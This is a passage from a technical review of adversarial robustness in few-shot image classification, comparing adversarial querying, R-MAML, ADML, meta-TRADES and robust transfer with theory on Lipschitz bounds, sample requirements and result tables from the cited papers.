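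Kumano's image experiments support the direction of the result under looser conditions. Along with the gains in robust accuracy, clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3.4 points on Caltech-256. These models used ordinary softmax attention, but each task supplied 50 labelled examples per class, far more than a typical few-shot benchmark. The model received each photograph as 512 numbers, its coordinates along the directions in which the training photographs vary most, and the attacker changed those numbers rather than the pixels. The experiments therefore leave out the deep feature extractor between the pixels and the head in the learners described earlier.

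An earlier paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (2026), gave the first theoretical evidence that robustness could transfer in this way. It covered transformers with a single linear layer and allowed only two sizes of feature, large and small, in fixed directions. Its guarantee was for the average margin under attack (the mean of y times the score), which does not determine accuracy. A model with a margin of +10 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half has an average margin of 4.5 but an error rate of 50%. The newer theorems bound the error rate itself and allow any number of layers and any feature sizes.

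### Where the fragility sits

The two-feature problem also suggests that a few-shot learner's fragility comes mainly from parts other than its head. ProtoNet's head compares an input with the average of each class. If it worked directly on the two raw features, with enough examples for accurate averages, its weights would be proportional to μ, or (1, 0.2). Its clean error would be 14.9% and its error under attack 29.8%, which is close to the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack.

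A trainable extractor placed before this head can rescale the features. Clean accuracy is highest when the extractor multiplies the precise feature by 10, so that both features have a standard deviation of 1. The class averages are then ±(1, 2) in the rescaled features. In terms of the original inputs, the weight on the precise feature is 2 × 10 = 20, which gives the same fragile classifier as before, with weights (1, 20). The head still only compares distances to averages, so all of the fragility comes from the rescaling, which training introduced because it raises clean accuracy.

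The Lipschitz constant measures the most that an extractor can stretch a change. For an extractor φ, it is the smallest number K such that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose that φ(x) lies on the correct side of the head's decision boundary, at a distance m from it. This distance is the feature margin. A change δ to the input moves the feature vector by at most K‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change as long as

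‖δ‖ < m / K.

In the two-feature problem, K is 10 and an average input has a margin of √5, about 2.24. The guarantee therefore covers changes up to 0.22, slightly less than the true distance to the boundary, 0.25. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the feature vector by up to 5, more than twice the margin.

Robustness therefore cannot be judged from the margin alone. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 makes the margin 1,000 times wider, but it also multiplies K by 1,000, so the protected distance does not change. The less robust head can even have the wider margin. On the stretched features, the head that is best under attack gives an average input a margin of 1.09, compared with 2.24 for the fragile head, because it nearly ignores the precise feature, which accounts for most of the distance between the classes.

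MetaOptNet can use a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the support examples, and still score 0% under attack, because that margin is measured in feature space and the attacker alters the queries, not the support examples. For a Mini-ImageNet photograph with values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean change of up to 4.6. If the network can stretch a change by a factor of up to K, guaranteeing an unchanged prediction would need a margin of more than 4.6K, and nothing in ordinary training keeps K small. Goldblum and colleagues conclude from MetaOptNet's failure that fitting the head robustly is not enough when the rest of the network had ordinary training.

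An extractor with a large Lipschitz constant K could still be robust around natural photographs, because K describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere and m/K is therefore only a lower bound on the true safe distance. A score of 0% could result from either a large K or a small m. Experiments that replace only the extractor give stronger evidence.

In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) trained an 18-layer extractor on attacked images of the base classes, froze it, and fitted an ordinary linear head to clean examples of the novel classes. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the learner scored 61.35% on clean queries and 30.63% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Undefended learners with extractors of the same depth had stayed below 1% at that budget. The support set contained no attacked images, so the learner's robustness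 came from the extractor.

Even with a robust extractor, the choice of head can reduce robustness. In a further test, Subramanya and Pirsiavash enlarged the support set with artificial feature vectors, sampled from Gaussian distributions based on statistics of similar base classes, and fitted a logistic regression to the enlarged set. With the same extractor, clean accuracy on 5-shot tasks fell only from 61.35% to 59.78%, but robust accuracy fell from 30.63% to 19.49%, just below chance level. They suspect that the many artificial clean examples bias the head towards boundaries that are not robust. If so, fitting the head to clean examples causes the same problem as training the extractor for clean accuracy.

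### Too few examples to start again

If the extractor is the source of the weakness, a learner that also adapts its extractor to each task, as MAML does, could in principle correct it. Goldblum and colleagues took MAML models with ordinary training and changed only the adaptation, attacking the support images with 7-step PGD while the model learned from them. They hoped to avoid the extra computation of adversarial training during meta-learning. They then attacked the queries with 20-step PGD as before.

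| MAML, ordinary training | Clean, ordinary adaptation | Clean, adversarial adaptation | Attacked, ordinary adaptation | Attacked, adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 45.04% | 33.18% | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 60.25% | 32.45% | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | 91.50% | 91.60% | 68.46% | 74.66% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | 97.12% | 97.71% | 82.28% | 87.94% |

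On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, adversarial adaptation raised robust accuracy by only a point and a half and cut clean accuracy almost in half. This is probably because the model has to learn the correct labels from attacked support images whose feature vectors, in a fragile network, resemble those of other classes. On Omniglot, where the undefended model already resists most attacks, adversarial adaptation raised robust accuracy by about six points without lowering clean accuracy.

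Adaptation did not make the network robust in this experiment, but the experiment does not establish why. Adaptation took ten gradient steps, while adversarial training of an ordinary network takes many thousands. The starting weights had also been trained for adaptation to clean support images. More steps or different starting weights might have helped, even with the same 25 photographs.

Attacking the support images brings no benefit with a robust extractor either. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used their adversarially trained extractor to compare heads fitted to clean support images with heads fitted to attacked ones. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 19.56% with clean images, 18.83% with images attacked by 7-step PGD, and 19.01% with images attacked by 20-step PGD. The differences are hardly larger than the sampling error, and all three scores are below chance.

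### How many examples robustness takes

There is a theoretical reason to expect a small support set to limit robustness more than clean accuracy. Kumano cites the usual reference, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), for the finding that a given level of robust accuracy often requires more training examples than the same level of clean accuracy. Kumano then proves an analogous result for the number of labelled examples within a new task, the quantity that matters in few-shot learning.

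The theorem covers problems in which the length of μ grows like √d, the variances stay within fixed limits, and the attacker can cancel all of μ except a remainder of roughly constant length. In high dimensions, a linear transformer needs only one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error on clean queries. To do the same on attacked queries, it needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to √d, whatever its depth.

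For example, suppose d is 10,000, every feature has variance 1, μ has length 100, and the attacker's budget is 99. If the learner knows μ perfectly, an average query has a score of 100. The attack lowers that score to 1, and the error under attack is 15.9%.

Now suppose the learner estimates the direction of μ by averaging its examples, each multiplied by its label. With one example, the estimate is μ plus noise. In 10,000 dimensions the noise also has a length of about 100 and is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the estimate is about 45 degrees off. The learner still makes practically no errors on clean queries, because the average score is 71 with a standard deviation of 1. The attack subtracts 99, which lowers the average score to −28, and the learner gets practically every query wrong. With 50 examples, the average score is 99.01 before the attack and 0.01 after it, and the error rate under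 attack is about 49%. With 500 examples, that error rate is 18.4%.

All features have the same variance here, so r is 1 and the clean and robust optima coincide. This failure therefore comes entirely from the shortage of examples, not from the training objective. Scarcity is a separate obstacle that remains after adversarial training has corrected the objective. However, it cannot be the main reason undefended learners score zero, because ordinary image classifiers with plentiful training data also lose nearly all of their accuracy under strong attacks.

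The theorem depends on an attacker who can cancel almost the whole difference between the classes, so it does not rule out robust one-shot classification against weaker attacks. If the budget in the numerical case were 50 instead of 99, a single example would leave an average score of 21 after the attack, and errors would again be rare. The theorem also does not give the number of examples needed for photographs. The square root of the 21,168 values in a Mini-ImageNet image is 145, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor, and photographs are not Gaussian.

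The theorem's result depends on how many directions of random variation can tilt the learner's estimate. A feature extractor that removes most of the irrelevant variation, without stretching what remains, should leave less for the support set to determine. Such an extractor has to be learned from the base classes, which in Mini-ImageNet supply 38,400 training photographs, compared with five in the support set of a 1-shot task.

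## Adversarial training inside meta-learning, and what it costs

In a meta-learner, adversarial training can attack the support images in the inner loop, the query images in the outer loop, or both. In the experiments, attacking only the queries works better, because attacks on the support images add computing time without adding robustness. Even query-only training lowers most learners' clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, and much of the later work tries to reduce this loss.

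### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues change one term of the meta-learning objective. With A(θ, S) again standing for the parameters after adaptation to support set S, adversarial querying (AQ) seeks to

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ].

The support set enters unaltered, and the maximum applies only to the query image x. One round of training has five steps:

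1. Draw a batch of tasks from the base classes.
2. Adapt the model to each task's clean support images.
3. Run PGD on the task's query images against the adapted model.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked queries and its gradient with respect to the shared parameters θ, going back through the adaptation in step 2.
5. Average the gradients over the tasks and update θ.

Because of step 4, training does not look for parameters that classify robustly as they stand. It looks for parameters from which clean adaptation produces a robust classifier. This is also what the test measures. AQ works with any learner whose adaptation is differentiable. The table gives clean accuracy first and then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

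| Learner with AQ | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 33.31% / 17.69% | 52.04% / 27.99% | 42.33% / 26.48% | 63.53% / 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 37.91% / 20.59% | 57.87% / 31.52% | 52.38% / 32.33% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 43.74% / 18.37% | 60.71% / 28.08% | 53.27% / 30.74% | 71.07% / 43.79% |

Without AQ, all three learners score 0.00% under the same attack. MetaOptNet has the highest clean accuracy in every column and R2-D2 the highest robust accuracy. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, each learner keeps roughly half of its above-chance accuracy under attack. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 keeps 30% of that accuracy, ProtoNet 25% and MetaOptNet 20%. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, all three are near or below chance under attack.

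### Attacking the support images as well

Attacking the support set alone would train the model for high clean accuracy after adversarial adaptation, which is not the aim. Attacking both sets is a more plausible alternative, which Goldblum and colleagues tested with MAML. They also retested ADML, an older method that attacks both sets in a different way. They adapted each trained model to new tasks using clean support images and, separately, attacked ones.

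| MAML training, 5-shot | Clean | Attacked, clean adaptation | Attacked, adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, queries attacked (AQ) | 33.45% | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| Mini-ImageNet, both attacked | 29.98% | 22.55% | 23.03% |
| Mini-ImageNet, ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% | 20.23% |
| Omniglot, queries attacked (AQ) | 97.27% | 95.85% | 96.14% |
| Omniglot, both attacked | 95.61% | 77.73% | 95.65% |
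| Omniglot, ADML | 97.31% | 94.19% | 94.82% |

Attacking both sets did not raise robust accuracy in any of these comparisons. On Omniglot, a model trained this way scored 77.73% after clean adaptation, below undefended MAML's 82.28%, and 95.65% after adversarial adaptation. A model trained to adapt from attacked support images apparently needs such images at test time too, so whoever deploys it would have to run an attack for every new task.

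In the 1-shot tests, attacking both sets again did worse than AQ on Omniglot (82.23% against 88.72%) and slightly better on Mini-ImageNet (19.07% against 17.9%). The Mini-ImageNet result is weak evidence because both scores are below chance.

NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Goldblum and colleagues objected that it does not explain these findings. One expected attacks on the support images to increase robustness. The mismatch between training and testing explains the poor Omniglot score after clean adaptation, but not why the extra attacks bring no benefit when adaptation is adversarial too. A likely reason is that the outer loop already penalises any adaptation that leaves the queries vulnerable, so attacking the support images makes the task harder to learn without giving the outer loop a better target.

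ADML comes from Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, the first attempt to make a meta-learner robust. It creates an attacked copy S_adv of each support set and adapts the shared parameters separately to the two versions:

θ_adv = θ − α ∇L(θ; S_adv) and θ_clean = θ − α ∇L(θ; S).

ADML then computes the loss of θ_adv on clean queries and the loss of θ_clean on attacked queries, and updates θ to reduce both. Yin and colleagues intend this opposition between the inner and outer loops to produce shared parameters that handle both kinds of image. They compared ADML with a simpler method that mixes clean and attacked images in both loops. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, attacking the queries reduced the simpler method's accuracy from 57.13% to 41.65%, but ADML's only from 59.38% to 57.03%. These tests used FGSM, a weak one-step attack. Under 20-step PGD, Goldblum and colleagues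 measured ADML's accuracy at 18.49%, which is below chance.

One of ADML's two branches adapts the model on clean support images and evaluates it on attacked queries, as AQ does. The other adapts on attacked support images and evaluates on clean queries, which could explain why ADML has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than AQ. If the clean queries are the reason, replacing the second branch with an ordinary loss on clean queries should work as well, without attacking the support images.

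### Separate weights for the two loops

Wang and colleagues built a method, R-MAML, that makes this comparison possible. Let L(θ; D) be the ordinary loss on a set of images D, and R(θ; D) the loss after an attack on each image. R-MAML gives the attacked loss a separate weight in each loop:

- inner loop: θ′ minimises L(θ′; S) + γ_in · R(θ′; S), starting from θ
- outer loop: θ minimises the average over tasks of L(θ′; Q) + γ_out · R(θ′; Q), where Q is the query set

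Setting both weights to zero gives ordinary MAML. AQ is the limiting case in which γ_in is zero and γ_out grows without bound, which makes the clean query loss negligible.

Wang and colleagues tested R-MAML on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network, at a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. Goldblum and colleagues tested at four times that budget, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Setting γ_in to zero gave nearly the same robust accuracy as keeping both weights positive, at every test budget from 2/255 to 10/255. For the model with γ_in at zero, adversarial adaptation at test time raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. A robust outer loop is therefore sufficient, which agrees with the MAML experiments of Goldblum and colleagues.

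Wang and colleagues also examined the extractors by changing photographs to maximise the value of one randomly chosen feature. The changes traced the outlines and colours of objects with either robust model, but not with ordinary MAML. This suggests that adversarial training in the outer loop alone produces a similar extractor, although pictures for a single feature are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores.

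| Training, 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, budget 2/255 | Clean | Attacked | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| AQ | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML, γ_in = 0, γ_out = 0.2 | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| The same with a one-step attack | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |
| The same, adapting only the head | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |

The one-step attack in the fourth row is FGSM from a random starting point within the perturbation budget. Using it instead of 10-step PGD during training saves ten minutes per epoch and barely changes clean or robust accuracy. The test still used 10-step PGD.

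Compared with AQ, R-MAML gains 11.3 points of clean accuracy and loses 2 points of robust accuracy. That loss cuts the margin of robust accuracy over chance by about 40%, from 4.9 points to 2.9.

Duan, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, argue that most of R-MAML's advantage comes from how it weights the clean and attacked losses. R-MAML sets γ_out to 0.2, so the clean loss counts five times as much as the attacked loss. When they retrained it with equal weights on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, it scored 37.16% on clean queries and 27.87% under attack, compared with 37.77% and 27.15% for ADML and 34.69% and 28.08% for AQ. R-MAML no longer led ADML in clean accuracy, so the published version is largely a different compromise between the two losses rather than a better defence.

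The same figures support the suspicion about ADML's second branch, which attacks the support images. R-MAML replaces that branch with an ordinary loss on clean queries and gets almost the same result, so the attack has no visible benefit.

### Adding a contrastive loss

Wang and colleagues' most accurate defended model adds a loss that needs no labels. Contrastive learning takes two versions of one photograph, such as two different crops, and trains the extractor to give them similar feature vectors. If r is the feature vector of one version, r⁺ that of the other, and r⁻ that of a different photograph, the loss is

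−log [ exp(r·r⁺/τ) / ( exp(r·r⁺/τ) + Σ exp(r·r⁻/τ) ) ],

where the sum runs over many other photographs and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Wang and colleagues count the attacked version of a photograph as one of its versions. The loss therefore directly favours an extractor whose output an attack can barely move.

On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, the contrastive model scored 38.60% on clean queries and 26.81% under attack, against 29.6% and 24.9% for AQ. Reweighting alone would normally raise one accuracy and lower the other, so it does not explain a gain in both. But the comparison depends on how well AQ was trained. In Duan and colleagues' rerun, on nominally the same test, AQ reached 34.69% and 28.08%, with higher robust accuracy than the contrastive model. The two runs of AQ differ by 3.2 points under attack, more than the 1.9 points by which the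 contrastive model beat AQ.

The evidence is stronger on 1-shot CIFAR-FS, at a budget of 8/255. The contrastive model scored 41.25% on clean inputs and 29.33% under attack. AQ scored 31.25% and 26.34% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and 32.08% and 26.49% in the rerun by Duan and colleagues. The gain of about three points under attack therefore does not depend on a poorly trained baseline. In the 5-shot test, the contrastive model's robust accuracy was 35.30%, only 0.2 points above the rerun of AQ.

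Extra unlabelled images helped less. When Wang and colleagues added as many unlabelled ImageNet images as Mini-ImageNet contains, robust accuracy rose from 23.56% to 25.51%, but clean accuracy fell from 39.06% to 37.1%.

### Which layers adapt, and which head

Because MAML adapts the whole network, it could damage the robust extractor that AQ produces. Goldblum and colleagues trained a version that adapts only the last layer, both in training and at test time. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 33.45% to 40.06% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%. They cite earlier work on transfer learning in which retraining the early layers of a robust network made it less robust.

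The gain does not appear in R-MAML, where adapting only the head lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 37.46% and hardly changed robust accuracy. It is unclear why the two results differ, because the experiments use different numbers of labelled examples and different budgets, and only one includes a clean query loss. In both, the model stays robust when the extractor is fixed, and in R-MAML fixing it also cuts training time by a third.

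R2-D2, MetaOptNet and ProtoNet never adapt their extractors, yet their robust accuracies differ. To see how much of this comes from the head, Goldblum and colleagues trained all three with AQ on the extractor design of R2-D2. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Head on the R2-D2 extractor design | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
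| Ridge regression (R2-D2) | 20.59% | 31.52% | 32.33% | 44.80% |
| Support vector machine (MetaOptNet) | 18.81% | 24.68% | 29.57% | 41.90% |
| Class centres (ProtoNet) | 18.24% | 28.39% | 26.48% | 40.59% |

Ridge regression leads in every column and beats the support vector machine by 6.8 points on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. With ordinary training on the same design, the two heads have nearly equal clean accuracies, 73.02% and 73.15%, so comparing them on clean images would not show the difference.

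Goldblum and colleagues conclude that R2-D2's robustness comes from its head, not its extractor, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it fixes only the extractor's design. The extractor's weights still differ, since each head takes part in meta-training and affects the weights that result. Ridge regression might classify attacked features better, or it might lead AQ to a better extractor. Fitting all three heads to one frozen extractor would separate the two explanations. The extractor's design also matters, since MetaOptNet reaches 28.08% on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with its own, more powerful extractor and only 24.68% with R2-D2's.

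### Denoising and image cleaning

Goldblum and colleagues also tried two other kinds of defence on R2-D2, both of which had worked for ordinary classifiers. One was denoising blocks, extra layers that smooth out the noise a perturbation causes in the network's feature maps. They inserted these blocks at several depths of an AQ-trained R2-D2. With the blocks in the best position, after the fourth layer, the model scored 57.68% on clean 5-shot Mini-ImageNet queries and 31.14% under attack, slightly below the 57.87% and 31.52% it scored without them. Denoising blocks had previously succeeded in very large networks, so they may have failed here because few-shot feature extractors are small.

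Image cleaning leaves the classifier as it is and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. If it worked, it would make adversarial training unnecessary. DefenseGAN uses a generative network trained on natural images and replaces each test image with the most similar image that the network can produce. The superresolution defence first filters the image to remove noise and then uses a second network to restore sharp detail. Goldblum and colleagues put both in front of an R2-D2 with ordinary training, on 5-shot CIFAR-FS:

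| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| AQ | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| Superresolution | 35.15% | 23.00% |
| DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% |

The two cleaning defences have the same clean accuracy, 35.15%, which is odd for such different methods and might be a copying error. Both have much lower robust scores than AQ, even though the cleaning networks had an unfair advantage. Goldblum and colleagues trained them on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, including the novel classes, while a real few-shot application would have only a handful of images of those classes. Later attacks have also badly weakened DefenseGAN in ordinary image classification.

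### The price in clean accuracy

AQ lowers the clean accuracy of R2-D2 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet from 73.02% to 57.87%. On the same test, ProtoNet loses 18.2 points and MetaOptNet loses 17.4. MAML falls much further, from 60.25% to 33.45%. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, R2-D2, ProtoNet and MetaOptNet lose between 13 and 16 points.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers considered such losses too large for AQ to be useful in practice. Goldblum and colleagues reply in the paper that the most robust ImageNet classifiers of the time also lost about twenty points. Ordinary classifiers still lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with undefended ones, lists robust ImageNet classifiers with clean accuracies from 50% to 84% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 93.58% for the undefended reference. The loss remained substantial when each robust model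 was matched with an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture. Kumano's theorems imply that part of the loss is unavoidable whenever some informative features are more precise than others.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of the queries arrives attacked, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · C + p · R,

where C is clean and R robust accuracy. For 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the undefended R2-D2 has C = 73.02% and R = 0%, and the AQ-trained one has 57.87% and 31.52%. The two are equal at p = 15.15 / (15.15 + 31.52), or about 32%. AQ gives higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter about a third of the queries or more. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the break-even share is 23%. Another reviewer proposed the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which is the case p = 50%. It gives 44.7% for AQ and 36.5% for the undefended model. The calculation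 treats every mistake as equally costly. Where an attacker chooses the most harmful moment, as someone trying to deceive a face recognition system would, robustness can be worth more than this average implies.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget and the network. In Duan and colleagues' 1-shot Mini-ImageNet test at 2/255, AQ lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points for a four-layer network but only 3.9 for a twelve-layer network, from 53.27% to 49.36%. The larger network was also more robust, with 32.40% accuracy under PGD against 28.08%. But an 18-layer network did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests, where AQ lowered clean accuracy from 43.1% to 30.04% and robust accuracy was 20.05%, which is chance level. Such different results for the same method suggest that the details of training matter as much as the method.

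### Turning the dial with meta-TRADES

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, contains an explicit control for the compromise between clean and robust accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives its objective as

minimise over θ: E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ],

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the answer under attack. A larger 1/λ gives more weight to the second term.

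Goldblum and colleagues applied this loss to the queries after adaptation to a clean support set and called the result meta-TRADES. With R2-D2 on 5-shot tasks, they measured:

| Training of R2-D2 | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 56.02% | 30.96% | 66.29% | 45.59% |
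| meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 3 | 51.51% | 32.30% | 61.41% | 46.54% |
| meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 34.29% | 22.04% | 58.32% | 45.89% |

Tuning 1/λ can raise robust accuracy above AQ's, but it lowers clean accuracy by much more. Setting it to 3 adds 0.8 points of robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy; on CIFAR-FS it adds 1.7 and loses 7.8. In the 1-shot tests, setting it to 6 adds 1.4 points and loses 3.6 on Mini-ImageNet, and adds 1.2 and loses 8.0 on CIFAR-FS. The lowest setting is worse than AQ on both measures on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet.

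The drop at 1/λ = 6 on Mini-ImageNet is puzzling. A reviewer pointed out that in the original work on TRADES, more weight on the second term lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy. A constant answer makes the second term zero, so too much weight on it could push the model towards ignoring the image, but a clean accuracy of 34.29% is still well above chance. The 1-shot results at the same setting are 34.27% and 22.00%, almost identical to the 5-shot ones, although five examples per class normally give much higher accuracy than one. A mix-up between the two tests would explain the drop, and would mean that the row doesn't show how strong weights affect 5-shot learning.

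### Feature dimension and the number of training shots

Duan and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost clean accuracy in the features themselves. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of feature vectors varies most, and counted how many directions it takes to cover 90% of the variance. They call this count the intrinsic dimension. A low count means that the extractor describes images with few independent properties. On Mini-ImageNet, robust training cut the count for clean images from 80 to 22 when each training task had one support image per class:

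| Support images per class in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, clean images | 80 | 103 | 139 | 151 | 157 | 160 | 179 |
| Robust MAML, clean images | 22 | 41 | 59 | 60 | 71 | 86 | 89 |
| Robust MAML, adversarial noise | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The dimension of clean features grows with the number of support images in training, while that of the adversarial noise stays small. Duan and colleagues inferred that more support images in training would restore clean accuracy without much effect on robustness. Researchers usually train with as many images per class as the test provides. For 1-shot tests, Duan and colleagues trained with two or six instead, gave the clean and attacked query losses equal weight, and still tested with one. The table shows their results for the four-layer network on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet at 2/255:

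| Training | Clean | Attacked (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, 1 shot | 45.00% | 0.60% |
| AQ, 1 shot | 34.69% | 28.08% |
| R-MAML with equal weights, 1 shot | 37.16% | 27.87% |
| Duan and colleagues, 2 shots | 41.68% | 28.12% |
| Duan and colleagues, 6 shots | 43.82% | 26.71% |

With two training shots, clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher than R-MAML's at the same robustness. With six, clean accuracy comes within 1.2 points of undefended MAML's, but robust accuracy drops by about a point. Duan and colleagues also varied the weights of the two losses, from ten times more weight on the clean loss to five times more on the attacked one. Their two-shot method gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than R-MAML across this range, so reweighting the losses does not explain its advantage.

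The benefit is much smaller in 5-shot tests. Increasing the number of training shots from five to six raised clean accuracy from 55.85% to 57.03% but lowered robust accuracy from 36.30% to 35.84%, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement.

The results support the remedy better than the explanation for it. More training shots raise the dimension of ordinary MAML from 80 to 179 but lower its clean accuracy in 1-shot tests, which is the opposite of what should happen if a higher dimension caused higher clean accuracy. Duan and colleagues answer that about 80 dimensions suit a 1-shot task and that a model with more overfits when it adapts to a single example per class. The robust model with six training shots fits this account, since it has 86 dimensions and is nearly as accurate as undefended MAML. But 80 is the dimension of the ordinary 1-shot model, so the account only explains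 the results after the fact.

The 5-shot results also show that the link between dimension and clean accuracy is weak. With five training shots, robust training leaves only 71 of 157 dimensions, yet R-MAML's clean accuracy is just 2.8 points below that of ordinary MAML. A common cause could also produce the correlation. Training on attacked queries could lead a model to ignore precise but fragile features, which would reduce both the variety of its features and its clean accuracy. More training shots change the adaptation step as well as the dimension, so it is unclear from the experiment which change restores the accuracy. Testing the explanation would require changing the dimension alone, for example with a penalty on the features, while keeping the loss and the number of shots fixed.

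### Training time

A PGD attack with n steps needs n gradient computations before the usual one that updates the model, so AQ multiplies the number of gradient steps in training by n + 1. The increase in measured time is smaller and varies by learner. Goldblum and colleagues timed one epoch on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, and they trained each of these learners for 60 epochs:

| Learner | Hours per epoch, ordinary | Hours per epoch, AQ | 60 epochs, ordinary | 60 epochs, AQ |
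|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 0.047 | 0.065 | 2.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| R2-D2 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 4.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| MetaOptNet | 0.326 | 1.543 | 19.5 hours | 92.6 hours |

MetaOptNet takes almost five times as long to train with adversarial querying (AQ) as without it. With AQ, it also takes more than eight times as long as R2-D2, which is more robust. Attacking the support set as well as the query set would double the number of attacks.

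Training with fewer adaptation steps also saves time. Duan and colleagues cut the inner-loop steps during training from five to as few as one. Their method lost almost no accuracy, while AQ, ADML and R-MAML could lose noticeable clean or robust accuracy.

### Later work

AQ has few direct successors from 2025 and 2026. The closest is Kumano's adversarial training of in-context transformers, which also attacks only the queries. Kumano selected models by their loss under 20-step PGD on validation classes, then measured the gains described above with two stronger attacks, 100-step APGD and 100-step FAB. These results support attacking only the queries, though for a different kind of learner.

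*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses meta-learning to train radio-signal classifiers to handle unfamiliar attacks at test time, whereas few-shot image classifiers have to handle unfamiliar classes. Each training task pairs one attack method with one substitute model, which the attacker uses in place of the classifier to compute perturbations. The inner loop adapts the classifier to that pairing, and the outer loop improves the starting point for the next one.

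Researchers have also used adversarial training when adapting large pretrained models. In *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs*, Yang, Liu and Wei train small add-on modules for such a model across few-shot tasks, perturbing both the weights and the input images.

Some work on image benchmarks had already moved away from training on small tasks before 2025. *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* (2022) argues that training on too many few-shot tasks may make a model overfit the base classes and so reduce its robustness on new ones. It instead learns one robust feature extractor, then applies it to the new tasks. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) finds that learning to compare images and learning to recognise fixed classes produce different kinds of robustness, and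 combines the two.

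## Whether robustness learned on one set of classes carries over to new ones

Adversarial querying (AQ) trains a learner on many small tasks and attacks their query images. Robust transfer instead applies ordinary adversarial training to all the base classes at once, then replaces the network's last layer with a new head fitted to the clean support images of each novel task. If robust transfer works as well as AQ, few-shot learners can directly use advances in ordinary adversarial training. Each method has outperformed the other in published comparisons, and the disagreement seems to come partly from how well the researchers trained the losing method.

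### The case for training on tasks

Goldblum and colleagues trained the extractors of their learners both ways and gave each transferred extractor the same head as its AQ counterpart. The table shows 5-shot accuracy on clean queries and then under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, robust transfer | Mini-ImageNet, AQ | CIFAR-FS, robust transfer | CIFAR-FS, AQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
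| ProtoNet | 31.14% / 22.31% | 52.04% / 27.99% | 45.98% / 35.63% | 63.53% / 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 39.13% / 25.33% | 57.87% / 31.52% | 53.26% / 33.33% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 50.23% / 22.45% | 60.71% / 28.08% | 60.72% / 35.11% | 71.07% / 43.79% |
| MAML | 32.79% / 18.03% | 33.45% / 23.07% | – | – |

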